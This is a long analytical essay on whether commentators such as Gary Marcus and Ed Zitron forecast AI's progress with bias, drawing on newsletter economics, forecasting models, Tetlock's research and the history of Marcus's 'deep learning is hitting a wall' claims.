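Marcus came to AI from psychology. In a podcast conversation that 龙 published in Chinese in *“AI空头”思考*, he explains that he was mostly studying human minds when neural networks became popular again in 2012, but he immediately recognised them as the systems he had examined in his doctoral thesis.

Marcus illustrates his complaint that networks can't extrapolate with an example in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. An ordinary program expresses the rule "repeat whatever number you are given" with a symbol, *x*, that can stand for any number, so it works on numbers nobody has tried. Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he then gave it an odd number, it tended to produce a number ending in 0, because nothing in its training had taught it to put a 1 in the last place. A person sees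 the rule immediately, and Marcus concluded that minds must have something like *x* in them and that AI would need it too. In the podcast he says he believes he was the first to point out that such networks would hallucinate, meaning they would state falsehoods as fluently as facts.

His companies came later. He sold the first, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber and then launched Uber's AI research laboratory. Joyner remarked at the time that you might expect him to be one of AI's biggest cheerleaders. Enthusiasm about AI had earned him money and a good job, but he kept saying that deep learning had serious limits. In 2019 he co-founded Robust.AI, a robotics company, with Brooks and others.

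Neither company gives Marcus anything like LeCun's stake in the outcome. He sold the first one years before ChatGPT appeared. If he still has shares in the second, it isn't obvious how they would affect his views, because a company that makes robots could put LLMs in them and profit as they improve. His main stake is his reputation, which is tied to the claim that AI will need symbols, a more specific claim than "LLMs will stall".

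Marcus now says that pure scaling stopped producing gains in about 2024, and that AI's improvement since then has come from symbolic tools placed around LLMs. One example is a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run a small program. Another is the harness, a program around the model that uses ordinary if-then rules and loops to check its output and control its next step. A third, in mathematics, is a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof suggested by an LLM. He calls some of the results impressive. He thinks the companies won't admit where the gains come from, because they tell investors that more money and bigger models will solve everything.

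He has a point, because code interpreters and proof checkers are symbolic programs, and he recommended combinations of this general kind when many in the field thought them old-fashioned. If he had predicted that AI would improve once developers combined the two traditions, and that happened, he should get credit.

Marcus's view can explain either outcome, which is a reason for caution. If LLMs had stalled, he would have been right about LLMs, and since they have improved, he says he was right about symbols. That would be convenient for someone intent on protecting his reputation, but it doesn't make the view false, and it can be tested. Researchers could compare an older and a newer model with interpreters and other tools switched off for both. If most of the improvement disappears, Marcus is right about its source, but if most of it remains, the networks themselves have got much better,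 which would count against his account.

Even that test would leave room for disagreement. Marcus sees a model that writes and runs a program as a hybrid system. A defender of LLMs could answer that the network learned to write the program from examples, without built-in rules, and that using a calculator doesn't show that a person's brain is inadequate. I don't think the word "neurosymbolic" is precise enough to settle this.

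Marcus would lose less money than LeCun by changing his position, but perhaps more of his public identity. LeCun would still be known for building convolutional networks, while Marcus is best known to the public as a critic of neural networks. If neural networks reached human level with no symbolic help, the main argument of his thirty years of work would have failed. He can give ground gradually, though, because whenever a system that uses tools succeeds, he can accept the success and keep his theory by counting the tools as symbolic help.

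### What the history and study of science add

Two careers are too few to show how much working on a rival approach biases people in general. The closest historical case is the fight over the perceptron, an early neural network developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leading figures in symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines can't do.

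The best-known limitation is that a perceptron with two inputs cannot switch on when exactly one input is 1 and stay off otherwise. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* is at least 0. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert knew that a second layer of units solves this problem, but they judged, without proof, that extending the approach to more layers would probably be sterile.

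For *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran examined documents and interviewed participants. He found that neural network researchers already knew about many of the limits and had been looking for ways to train more layers. In his account, people came to treat *Perceptrons* as proof that the whole approach was finished partly because symbolic AI was becoming established and its proponents had the money and authority to get that reading accepted. Papert acknowledged in 1988 that hostility had gone into the work, and that he and Minsky had objected to neural networks using up funding and effort. The judgement that the approach was finished began to look badly wrong in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers.

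The perceptron dispute is about as relevant to forecasting as a historical case can be. Critics with a rival approach made a sound technical argument, then added a forecast that went beyond it. Rosenblatt's side also erred in its own favour. In 1958 the US Navy, which funded his work, was telling reporters to expect a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious. But people tell this story because it ended so embarrassingly for the critics. By contrast, Brooks attacked symbolic AI in 1990 while promoting his own way of building robots, and symbolic AI did later lose its lead. Marcus thinks the influence of *Perceptrons* has been greatly exaggerated, though he agrees that the two camps have been hostile ever since.

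The available figures come from outside AI. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies. Among nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who had died while still active, and compared those scientists' small fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

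So a leading scientist's presence seems to keep out other ideas, including some good ones. Few of the stars had enough control over grants or journals to block anyone directly. The economists think outsiders mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous person and the group around him. This is evidence about who enters a field, not about what any star believed, let alone whether he forecast badly. It also comes from the life sciences, which are very different from companies racing to build AI.

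It is also unclear whether the study's findings count against LeCun or against supporters of LLMs. LeCun is a star, but in 2026 the established approach is the LLM. He complains that the laboratories all poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so nobody can risk trying anything different. If AI resembles the life sciences, it has too few outsiders with other approaches, and it is good that some of them are stubborn. A field may even need people who are overconfident in their own ideas, because nobody else would spend twenty years testing those ideas.

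The most direct evidence on bias comes from psychotherapy, where researchers often compare two treatments after helping to invent one or training in it. Psychologists call the resulting preference researcher allegiance. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (2013), by Thomas Munder and colleagues, combined 30 meta-analyses, each pooling many trials, and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and their results. Squaring that correlation shows that allegiance was associated with about 7% of the variation in results. This is a moderate association, large enough to matter but far too small to predict a trial's result from the researchers' allegiance. The correlation also depended on whether the people doing the meta-analysis already believed in allegiance bias, so research on allegiance may be biased in the same way.

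In 2012, Munder and another group of colleagues tested whether allegiance correlates with results only because researchers prefer therapies that work better. They looked only at comparisons between treatments for post-traumatic stress that earlier research had found about equally effective. If that were the only reason, allegiance should not have predicted results in these comparisons, but it still explained about 12% of the variation. I find this fairly persuasive, although it depends on the treatments really having been equal, and a therapist who believes in a treatment might deliver it better.

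A psychotherapist who prefers one treatment can affect a trial by training one group of therapists more thoroughly or choosing a weak version of the competing treatment. LeCun's doubts can't make OpenAI's models worse in the same way. But someone with a rival approach can choose which tests to run and which to quote. LeCun, for example, cited GPT-3's failures at a medical job that OpenAI had advised against. He can also work harder on his own approach, which could make a hopeful forecast about it come partly true. The psychotherapy results therefore justify more suspicion of a rival's experiments than of his predictions alone. We can't use them to calculate how much to correct either one, because nobody has yet compared forecasts about LLMs from equally expert people with and without a rival approach to defend.

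## Books, newsletters, talks and media demand

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm, writes a newsletter, hosts a podcast and has sold a book. He has no rival approach to AI to protect. A collapse of the AI industry would make him look right, but his readers already pay him, before anyone knows whether it will collapse. Marcus is partly in the same position, and so is everyone else who sells opinions about AI, whether skeptic or enthusiast. How far this could bias their forecasts depends on how much they earn and what they would lose by changing their minds.

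### What a newsletter can earn

Newsletter writers often announce how many subscribers they have but seldom say how many pay. Marcus claims over 123,000 subscribers for his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*. Reletter, a newsletter directory, puts the number who pay in the "thousands". Because every issue is free, his paying readers are more like donors than customers, and people seldom donate to a writer they think is wrong.

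Zitron's subscriber list has grown very fast. He told the podcaster Guy Kawasaki in *Ed Zitron* that he had 300 subscribers when he began in 2020. Zitron's *Thank You* (2024) puts the number at 49,250 by the end of 2024, up from 22,000 a year earlier. His *2025 A Retrospective* (2025) reports about 88,500 a year after that, and a goal of 150,000. His *About Where's Your Ed At* gives the latest number, 105,000.

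In 2025 Zitron added a premium edition, a long weekly piece that costs $70 a year or $7 a month. He hasn't published how many people buy it. In Sacra's interview *Justin Gage, founder of Technically, on how Substack earns its 10% take*, the writer of another newsletter said that about 2,000 of his 49,000 subscribers paid, or roughly 4%. The table applies that share, along with a lower and a higher one, to a list of 105,000 at $70 a year, as an illustration rather than an estimate of what Zitron earns.

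| Share who pay | Paying readers | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,050 | $73,500 |
| 4% | 4,200 | $294,000 |
| 10% | 10,500 | $735,000 |

Payment fees, taxes and an editor's wages would come out of this. At 1%, the newsletter would be a useful addition to a day job, while at 10% it would give its writer a strong reason not to alienate his readers. Outsiders don't know the true share, so they can't say which describes Zitron. He also sells sponsorships, at a price he calls extremely high, but says he doesn't need them.

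Writers can earn this much without predicting disaster. Benedict Evans, an analyst who reviews the week's technology news, sends his newsletter to close to 200,000 people and charges $150 a year for the premium edition, according to *Benedict's Newsletter*. If 4% of his readers paid, he would take in $1.2 million a year, about four times the middle figure in the table. The comparison is rough, because Evans covers the whole industry and some of his readers can probably charge the subscription to an employer. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that gloom about AI sells newsletters unusually well.

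Cool Zone Media, part of the radio company iHeartRadio, recruited Zitron to make his podcast, *Better Offline*, "as a direct result" of his newsletter. He sold his book later in 2024. Neither he nor iHeartRadio has published what the podcast pays him. Podcasts usually earn most of their money from advertising, and advertisers pay by the download. At the end of 2024 Zitron, half joking, begged his readers to download every episode and make their families do it too, because "I need download numbers". His newsletter, podcast and book all depend on the same opinions, so abandoning those opinions would put more than his newsletter revenue at risk.

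### Zitron's two businesses

The *Financial Times* profiled Zitron in September 2025, and Roush (2025) republished an extract in *The tech blogger who doesn't hold back*. In the extract, reporter Tabby Kinder called Zitron's posts "sneering manifestos". One ran to 13,000 words and began by suggesting that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was either a liar or an idiot. Kinder thought Zitron's audience remarkable because most popular technology commentators come from inside Silicon Valley and admire it.

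A month later, Tommy Craggs profiled him for *Wired*. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) prints an extract in which Craggs describes Zitron's "improbable little empire", which by then included a podcast in Spotify's top 20 for technology. Longreads, in recommending the profile, says Zitron is still a publicist, mostly for technology companies, some of them in AI. So he makes part of his living by seeking publicity for AI companies. Craggs writes that Zitron doesn't hide this contradiction but rarely discusses it.

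Kawasaki asked Zitron whether condemning the industry ever conflicted with pitching its stories. Zitron said he separates the two "quite aggressively" and that no client gets coverage in his newsletter or podcast. He takes clients he likes and respects, which rules out cryptocurrency companies, and he would never work for Meta, Google or Microsoft. He would probably take Apple, but says he would keep calling its App Store evil. When he broadcast from a trade show, he invited journalists on air before pitching clients' stories to them, so that neither favour could depend on the other.

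If he keeps to these rules, a client can't buy praise on the podcast. His fame can still help the agency, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He told Kawasaki that his clients seem to like his writing, because reporters who know his work also know he wouldn't bring them rubbish. So the newsletter probably wins him some public relations work, a benefit that subscriber counts wouldn't show.

Zitron's AI clients also give him a financial interest in his own forecast being wrong. He has been forecasting that many AI companies will run out of money, and those that do will stop paying for publicity. Critics can fairly ask how he squares promoting AI companies with calling OpenAI one of the most successful cons of all time. But they can't easily use the same clients to argue that he forecasts a crash for money, since he would lose some of them in a crash. How many he would lose depends on what they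 sell, because he attacks generative AI and the spending behind it, and he told Kawasaki that "AI" covers many older technologies too.

Zitron's agency doesn't depend on AI failing, either. He thinks generative AI mainly threatens people who write bland business copy, while his own specialty is persuading reporters to cover a client, which requires knowing what each reporter writes. He has kept the firm to a couple of colleagues and says it is doing very well. If that's right, he could give up the newsletter and still earn a living, so he depends less on his audience than a full-time newsletter writer would.

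### Books and talks

Penguin Random House will publish Zitron's book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*. He first expected it in 2026 and now expects it in mid-2027. His advance isn't public. He sold the book in 2024, so he has a small stake in its argument still holding up in 2027, as well as in making the argument. But the book's subject is broader than AI, and people could still hate search engines and social networks even if AI companies did well.

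MIT Press published Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), and Princeton University Press published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024). University presses generally pay authors much less than large commercial publishers do. Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con* with Harper, a commercial publisher. None of these writers has disclosed an advance, so any claim that their skepticism made them rich is a guess.

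Books that assume AI will become extremely powerful have done well. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which asked how people could control a machine far cleverer than they are, was a *New York Times* bestseller. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) were too. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a hostile history of OpenAI, also made the list, but it is about how a company uses its power, and a reader could accept all of it and still expect AI to improve every year. These titles are only examples, and bestseller lists don't show what authors earned. Still, an author who cared only about sales would have no obvious reason to predict that AI progress will stall rather than lead to catastrophe.

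Even less is public about talks. Marcus is listed with an agency, so clients can hire him, but how often they do and what they pay isn't public. News interviews usually pay nothing. Zitron counted at least 50 in 2025, including two with the BBC and one with NPR, and he benefits from them through listeners who subscribe afterwards. People in this trade have to attract attention before they can earn money from it, so it matters what kind of forecast attracts attention.

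### When publicity goes to whoever is right

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by the economists David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, offers a model to explain why economic forecasters with much the same information disagree so much. In the model, a forecaster's pay depends partly on accuracy over time and partly on publicity, which goes to whoever turns out to be right. The publicity is worth more when fewer people share it, so a forecaster can gain by picking an outcome that she thinks is unlikely but that hardly anyone else has picked.

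Suppose 100 commentators forecast whether AI will continue to progress or stall. Privately, they all think continued progress is 80% likely and a stall 20% likely. Those who forecast correctly will share a prize of 100 units, which represents all the invitations and new subscribers they gain for being right.

Suppose 90 of the 100 commentators forecast progress and 10 forecast a stall. The 90 share the prize 80% of the time, so each expects 0.8 × 100 / 90, or about 0.89. The 10 share it only 20% of the time, but each expects 0.2 × 100 / 10, or 2. A commentator who switches from forecasting progress to forecasting a stall would expect 0.2 × 100 / 11, or about 1.82, more than twice what she expected before. So commentators keep switching until 80 forecast progress and 20 forecast a stall, when everyone expects exactly 1 and nobody gains by switching.

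If a share *s* of the commentators forecast an outcome with probability *p*, each of them expects *p*/*s*. These expectations are equal only when *s* equals *p* for every outcome. The spread of public forecasts then matches the true odds, although no individual forecast matches the commentator's own beliefs. For example, if a stall has a one-in-five chance, a fifth of the commentators tell the public to expect one while privately thinking progress four times as likely.

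In this model, forecasters gain by taking any position that too few people hold relative to its probability, even a wildly optimistic one. For example, if steady improvement has a probability of 75%, a stall 20%, and a sudden leap to AGI within the year 5%, and only two people forecast the leap, each has an expected reward of 0.05 × 100 / 2, or 2.5. With 20 people forecasting a stall, each of them expects only 1, so more people will announce that AGI is nearly here until there are five of them.

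We also can't use it to tell who is sincere. If 20 of the 100 commentators honestly expect a stall, they fill the available places and nobody else has a reason to join them. An outsider would count 20 skeptics whether or not they were sincere. This could be the selection effect again, with the market making honest dissenters famous.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum tested the model on twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth from the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, so anyone who wanted only to be accurate could have stayed close to it, but many regularly differed from it by a lot. Independent forecasters, who have their own names to promote, differed most, as the model predicts. This is decent evidence that publicity affects what forecasters say, although independent forecasters could also differ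 from bank economists in temperament.

If the model applies to AI, the reward for predicting a crash should shrink as more people predict one. This may have begun to happen. Rose (2026), in *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, called Zitron "something of a cult figure" but noted that he was less of an outsider than before because concern about LLMs was growing. A commentator who wanted only to stand out would now have some reason to change position. Zitron has kept his, which is at least mild evidence that he believes it or that his readers reward him for something else.

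### When readers pay for agreement

The publicity model has an important gap when applied to AI, because no published figure shows whether AI has stalled in the way that the government's quarterly growth figures show which economist was right. A forecast that the bubble will eventually burst can stay open for years. With no agreed moment when someone wins, people have to decide whom to read on other grounds.

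*The Market for News* (2005), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, models a market where readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and newspapers can slant stories to please them. When all readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper but not more accurate, because they all slant the same way. When readers are divided, each newspaper moves toward an extreme to hold its own part of the audience. Someone who read all of them could still work out roughly what was true.

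Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $70 a year to read that AI is failing, another 1,000 would pay the same to read that it is about to change everything, and 100 would pay the same to read that it's hard to say. A writer could earn $70,000 from either of the large groups and $7,000 from the small one. The probability of a stall doesn't affect these amounts. If everyone became 99% sure of progress, the publicity contest would have room for only one person in 100 to forecast a stall, but this market would support skeptics for as long as their readers kept paying.

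Under the publicity model, a writer who is wrong gets nothing, but in a market for agreement he keeps his subscribers. Zitron's subscriber list more than doubled after the end of 2024, while his forecasts, on Luu's scoring, mostly failed. That looks much more like a market for agreement. Craggs thinks Zitron promises people who don't see much justice elsewhere that the industry will get its comeuppance. When the radio programme *On the Media* asked Zitron how he could be so certain of a collapse, he replied, "I feel it in my soul." Readers who want to share that feeling won't cancel their subscriptions because a forecast failed.

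But there are other reasons to subscribe. Zitron has published documents on what OpenAI spends, and several news organisations, including the *Financial Times*, followed up the story. Some readers will have paid for this reporting or for his humour. His largest claim, that the money will run out, is still unresolved, so a subscriber could think he has been too early rather than wrong. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know who cancels and when, and only Zitron has those records.

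A writer who depends on readers' approval may also come to believe what those readers reward. People call this audience capture, and Zalewski describes a version of it in which opinions harden into a personal brand. He adds that writers with more nuanced views get either no reaction or "scorn from both sides".

Zitron has described something close to the early part of audience capture. At the end of 2023, he says, he felt "kind of lost" and wasn't yet confident writing about big technology companies. During 2024 his pieces grew angrier and his mailing list doubled. Every time he worried that he had gone too hard or been too emotional, readers surprised him with an outpouring of support. He wrote that his favourite piece was also "the hardest I've gone". When he shied away from an idea, his editor would reassure him and take him through the argument.

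He deserves credit for reporting this so openly. It is good evidence that readers encouraged his harshness, but weaker evidence that they changed his forecasts. He also says he spent 2024 teaching himself financial analysis, and a person who studies OpenAI's losses for a year could become gloomier without any encouragement. The support he describes was mostly for his anger about what technology companies have done to their products, which is separate from whether AI will stall. Comparing his probabilities from before and after his audience grew would tell us more, but he hardly ever gives any.

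Luu agrees with Zalewski about the incentives and has seen many people turn into caricatures of themselves, but he thinks the opposite approach can work too. He cites Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI in a style Luu calls the opposite of clickbait. Luu suspects that Willison's blog has been the most widely read among programmers for three or four years, and guesses that Willison has a larger audience than Zitron among serious users of AI. Both claims are impressions rather than measurements. Sponsors pay Willison enough to work full time on open-source software.

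Luu also admits that his example is limited, because Zitron has a mass following that Willison could never get by accurately describing what is happening in AI. The difference may lie in what their readers can check. A programmer who reads that the latest model writes good code can try it the same day, and if the claim is false she'll stop trusting whoever made it. Someone who reads that OpenAI's accounts don't add up can't test the claim this way, so she has to judge whether the writer seems trustworthy, usually by whether he seems to be on her side. Audience capture should therefore be worse for commercial forecasts than for capability forecasts, and worse among people who don't use the technology.

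Some critics of AI also dislike these incentives. Anil Dash, a technologist whom Willison (2025) quoted, agreed with the substance of virtually every common critique of AI. But he complained that people had turned those critiques into a competition to be the most scathing online, and that this competition had done nothing to slow adoption.

### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) contains the best-known evidence on famous forecasters. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to forecast events. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave a probability to each. Tetlock collected more than 82,000 probabilities. He measured calibration, which is whether things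 an expert called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, and discrimination, which is whether the expert gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

The average expert did roughly as well as someone who gave every possibility the same chance. Some did better than others, and the difference depended much more on how they reasoned than on whether they were optimists or pessimists. Tetlock borrowed the names "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes, who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily, forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain nearly everything with one big idea.

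Tetlock also found that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident and less accurate than obscure ones. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner explain that editors look for people who can tell a simple, confident story, and those people tend to be hedgehogs.

Tetlock promised the experts anonymity, so the famous ones had nothing to gain by giving him dramatic forecasts, yet they were still overconfident. This suggests that they weren't just performing for television. The media may have chosen people who were already too sure of themselves, or years of attention may have made them so, but Tetlock's result doesn't show which.

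Tetlock's finding is a reason to be careful with every AI celebrity, not just the skeptics. Zitron and Marcus are well known, but Sam Altman and Elon Musk are far better known, and each of them also has a big idea. The finding is a tendency across a group of political and economic experts, so it can't establish that any particular famous person forecasts badly.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied people who become famous for one great forecast. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), they argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may well be a worse forecaster than someone who missed it. Poor forecasters put too much faith in weak evidence and so make more extreme predictions, which makes them more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one happens.

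Suppose that 10 of 100 forecasters are reckless, and each of them predicts a crash in half of all years, whether or not one is coming. The other 90 are careful and have some skill, and each predicts a crash in 6% of the years when one is coming and 3% of the others. In a crash year, we'd expect about five reckless forecasters and five or six careful ones to have predicted it. Nearly half of the forecasters whom newspapers then celebrate are reckless, compared with a tenth of the profession. A forecaster chosen from those who predicted the crash would do worse on average than one chosen from all 100.

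Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. For the survey, they counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. The economists who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes had worse forecasting records overall, and the one who correctly predicted the most of them had the worst record.

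When a forecaster gets a striking prediction right, we should check their other predictions before trusting the next one. The podcast Keen On America introduced Marcus by calling his warnings "eerily accurate" and saying that 2025 could be described as a year he had scripted in 2024. He may have earned the compliment, but we can't tell from his correct predictions alone. The same is true of an enthusiast who foresaw ChatGPT's success when hardly anyone else did. If a crash comes, Zitron will be famous for predicting it, but the crash alone won't show that his reasoning was good.

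### Whom reporters call

Journalists and podcast hosts decide which forecasters become prominent, and on AI they have relied heavily on industry sources. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or plans. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study predates ChatGPT by four years, and the balance could easily have changed since.

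Readers clearly want tougher reporting now. CJR's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026) describes *Wired* as unpopular with many people in technology and more popular than ever with everyone else, because it holds powerful companies to account. That kind of reporting doesn't require forecasts. A magazine that investigates how AI companies treat people gains readers whether or not LLMs stall, so its success doesn't mean that the public will pay for predictions of failure.

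Craggs describes Zitron as a go-to source for AI naysaying, whom programmes called when they needed someone to discuss the bubble bursting. In such cases the producer chooses the story before the guest, and will book someone who is certain there is a bubble over someone who thinks the odds are about even.

Hosts also choose which quotations to feature after they record an interview. Zitron told Kawasaki that generative AI would survive a crash and that the things LLMs can do are "pretty cool", but he objected to how companies sell them, to the environmental damage and to what he considers theft from writers and artists. Kawasaki's written introduction to the episode left out the compliment and included the line about OpenAI being a con. Anyone who read only the introduction would think Zitron more extreme than he was in the interview. Some of the extremity we see in prominent skeptics and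 enthusiasts may therefore come from how others quote them.

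## What skeptics do after a forecast fails

An unknown commentator can predict that AI will stall, watch it improve and change her mind without hurting her reputation, because nobody remembers what she said. If someone became famous for the same prediction, changing his mind would remove part of the reason people listen to him. He might lose subscribers who agreed with him, and opponents who had mocked him for years would say they were right all along. Every interview and article ties his reputation more closely to the prediction, whether or not he is paid for it.

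### Why a change of mind can look like incompetence

Even a rational person could become stubborn to protect their reputation. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) describes a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time and wants others to think she learns quickly. At first she exaggerates what she knows, because a capable manager would have good information and act on it boldly. Later she becomes too reluctant to change her investments when new information arrives, because a big change would suggest that her earlier information was bad.

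In a simplified version with commentators, suppose half are good and their first forecasts are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 60% of the time. Each commentator later learns whether his first forecast was right, but his audience doesn't. If they all reported honestly, 10% of the good ones and 40% of the others would change their forecasts. The audience should then put the probability that a commentator is good at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, if he changes his forecast, and at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, if he sticks to it. A commentator who learns he was wrong therefore has a reason to keep quiet. If every such commentator keeps quiet, the audience learns nothing from it and goes back to 50%, which is still much better for him than 20%.

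Unknown commentators avoid this penalty because they have no earlier forecast on record, but famous ones can avoid it only if the audience can see for itself that they were wrong. For example, if a famous skeptic says that no AI will ever pass a certain exam and an AI passes it the next day, denying the mistake will probably hurt him more than admitting it. We should therefore expect skeptics to be most stubborn about forecasts that have vague terms or no date, and forecasts that AI will stall often have both problems.

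### The excuses experts give

Tetlock, whose study of political experts found that famous ones forecast worse than obscure ones, also measured how far experts changed their minds. He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He called these answers reputational bets. According to CXO Advisory's summary of his book, he then compared the experts' revisions with Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising a probability.

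Suppose a skeptic is 80% sure that LLMs have reached their limits. She says the next model has a 10% chance of passing some difficult test if she's right and a 60% chance if she's wrong. The model passes. Her confidence should now be (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 40%, down 40 points. When Tetlock's experts were wrong, the foxes moved 59% as far as they should have and the hedgehogs only 19%. At those rates, a fox in the skeptic's position would end up about 56% sure and a hedgehog about 72%.

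Many of the experts Tetlock studied explained away their failed forecasts. Four of their excuses also come up in arguments about AI, among both skeptics and optimists.

One defense is that the forecast was almost right. Marcus wrote in February 2025 that his 2022 essay on deep learning hadn't specifically predicted "one more giant-across-the-board leap and no more", but that this was what had happened and it was broadly consistent with his warnings. Kurzweil, the futurist, did something similar when he scored 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because he thought they had missed the deadline by only a year or two. Without those 12, his own scoring gives an accuracy of 78%, not the 86% his admirers cite.

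Another excuse is that the forecast was right but early. Luu reports that many of Zitron's defenders say he "isn't wrong, he's just early". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

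Experts also blame outside changes that nobody could have expected them to foresee. When Marcus published his predictions for 2026, he said he didn't expect them to be as accurate as those for 2025, "for a happy reason". He thought the field had become more open to new ideas, which might lead to genuine progress. If AI improves faster than he predicted, he can say the field finally became more like what he had asked for. Elon Musk also gave his excuse in advance. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020, and in April 2020 he wrote that the technology was on course but regulatory approval was "the big unknown". At the end of 2020 the cars still needed a driver to watch them, so regulators were hardly the main obstacle.

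The last excuse is that the forecast was wrong for good reasons, usually caution. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and presented the delay as a useful trial for more powerful models. Skeptics about AI's capabilities can't use this excuse as easily, because a false forecast of a stall leaves people unprepared. The closest example is probably Marcus's argument in November 2024 that the United States had staked everything on LLMs. Spending some money on other approaches would be sensible insurance even if he were wrong about LLMs, although he thought he was right and wasn't making an excuse.

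Any of these excuses can be true. A forecaster can be early, and Hinton may well turn out to be right about radiology. But people apply the excuses very unevenly. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts often said a near miss shouldn't count against them, but almost nobody offered the same leniency to people who had forecast the opposite. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to allow for some of the excuses, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

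### The history of Marcus's "wall"

Marcus's most famous forecast is in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in the science magazine *Nautilus*. The essay is more cautious than its title, which sounds like a prediction that progress was about to stop. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that the field was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He cited research from DeepMind and Google suggesting that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also attacked the scaling laws, measurements showing that language models get better at predicting text as developers add data and computing power. He said these were only observations and might not hold forever.

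Most of Marcus's essay argues for combining neural networks with symbols. One of his examples was a 2021 contest to write programs that play NetHack, a game in which players explore a dungeon that is different every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1. Marcus ended by saying that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years, because researchers were becoming more open to such hybrids.

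In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012.

OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after the 2022 essay, and it was much better than GPT-3. Marcus has restated his argument many times since then. In April 2024, his *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* suggested that LLMs might be approaching a plateau. That November, *CONFIRMED* announced that "scaling is running out". It cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that adding more chips no longer made the models more intelligent, and a report that OpenAI's next model showed slower improvement. A month later, in his argument with Newton, Marcus explained that diminishing returns "doesn't mean zero improvement". He meant that developers could no longer predict from the scaling laws how much they would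 gain by adding data and computing power.

By 2026, Marcus was describing the essay more narrowly. He wrote on X that many people misremember it or never read it, and that it was "neither about revenue or AI's potential upper limits" (Marcus, 2026). He said he had argued that scaling LLMs alone wouldn't produce AGI and that developers would need to add symbolic tools. He called the substance of the essay "100% correct".

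Much in the essay supports this defence. Marcus never wrote that AI would stop improving, and he spent thousands of words on how it could improve. He had also granted in 2022 that bigger models were better in some ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander's side of an exchange from that year, quotes him as agreeing that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Critics who quote only his title are being unfair to him.

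But the 2022 essay also suggested that the limits might already have arrived, which his 2026 summary omits. In Fortune (2025), he said that the first signs that pure scaling might be hitting a wall came from industry leaks in November 2024. In *CONFIRMED* he dated his own first direct evidence to April 2024. By either date, he saw no direct sign of the wall until at least two years after he had said that LLMs might be running into it. He avoided a definite error by writing "may" and "perhaps", but a reader who took the essay as a guide to the next year or two of AI would have been badly misled.

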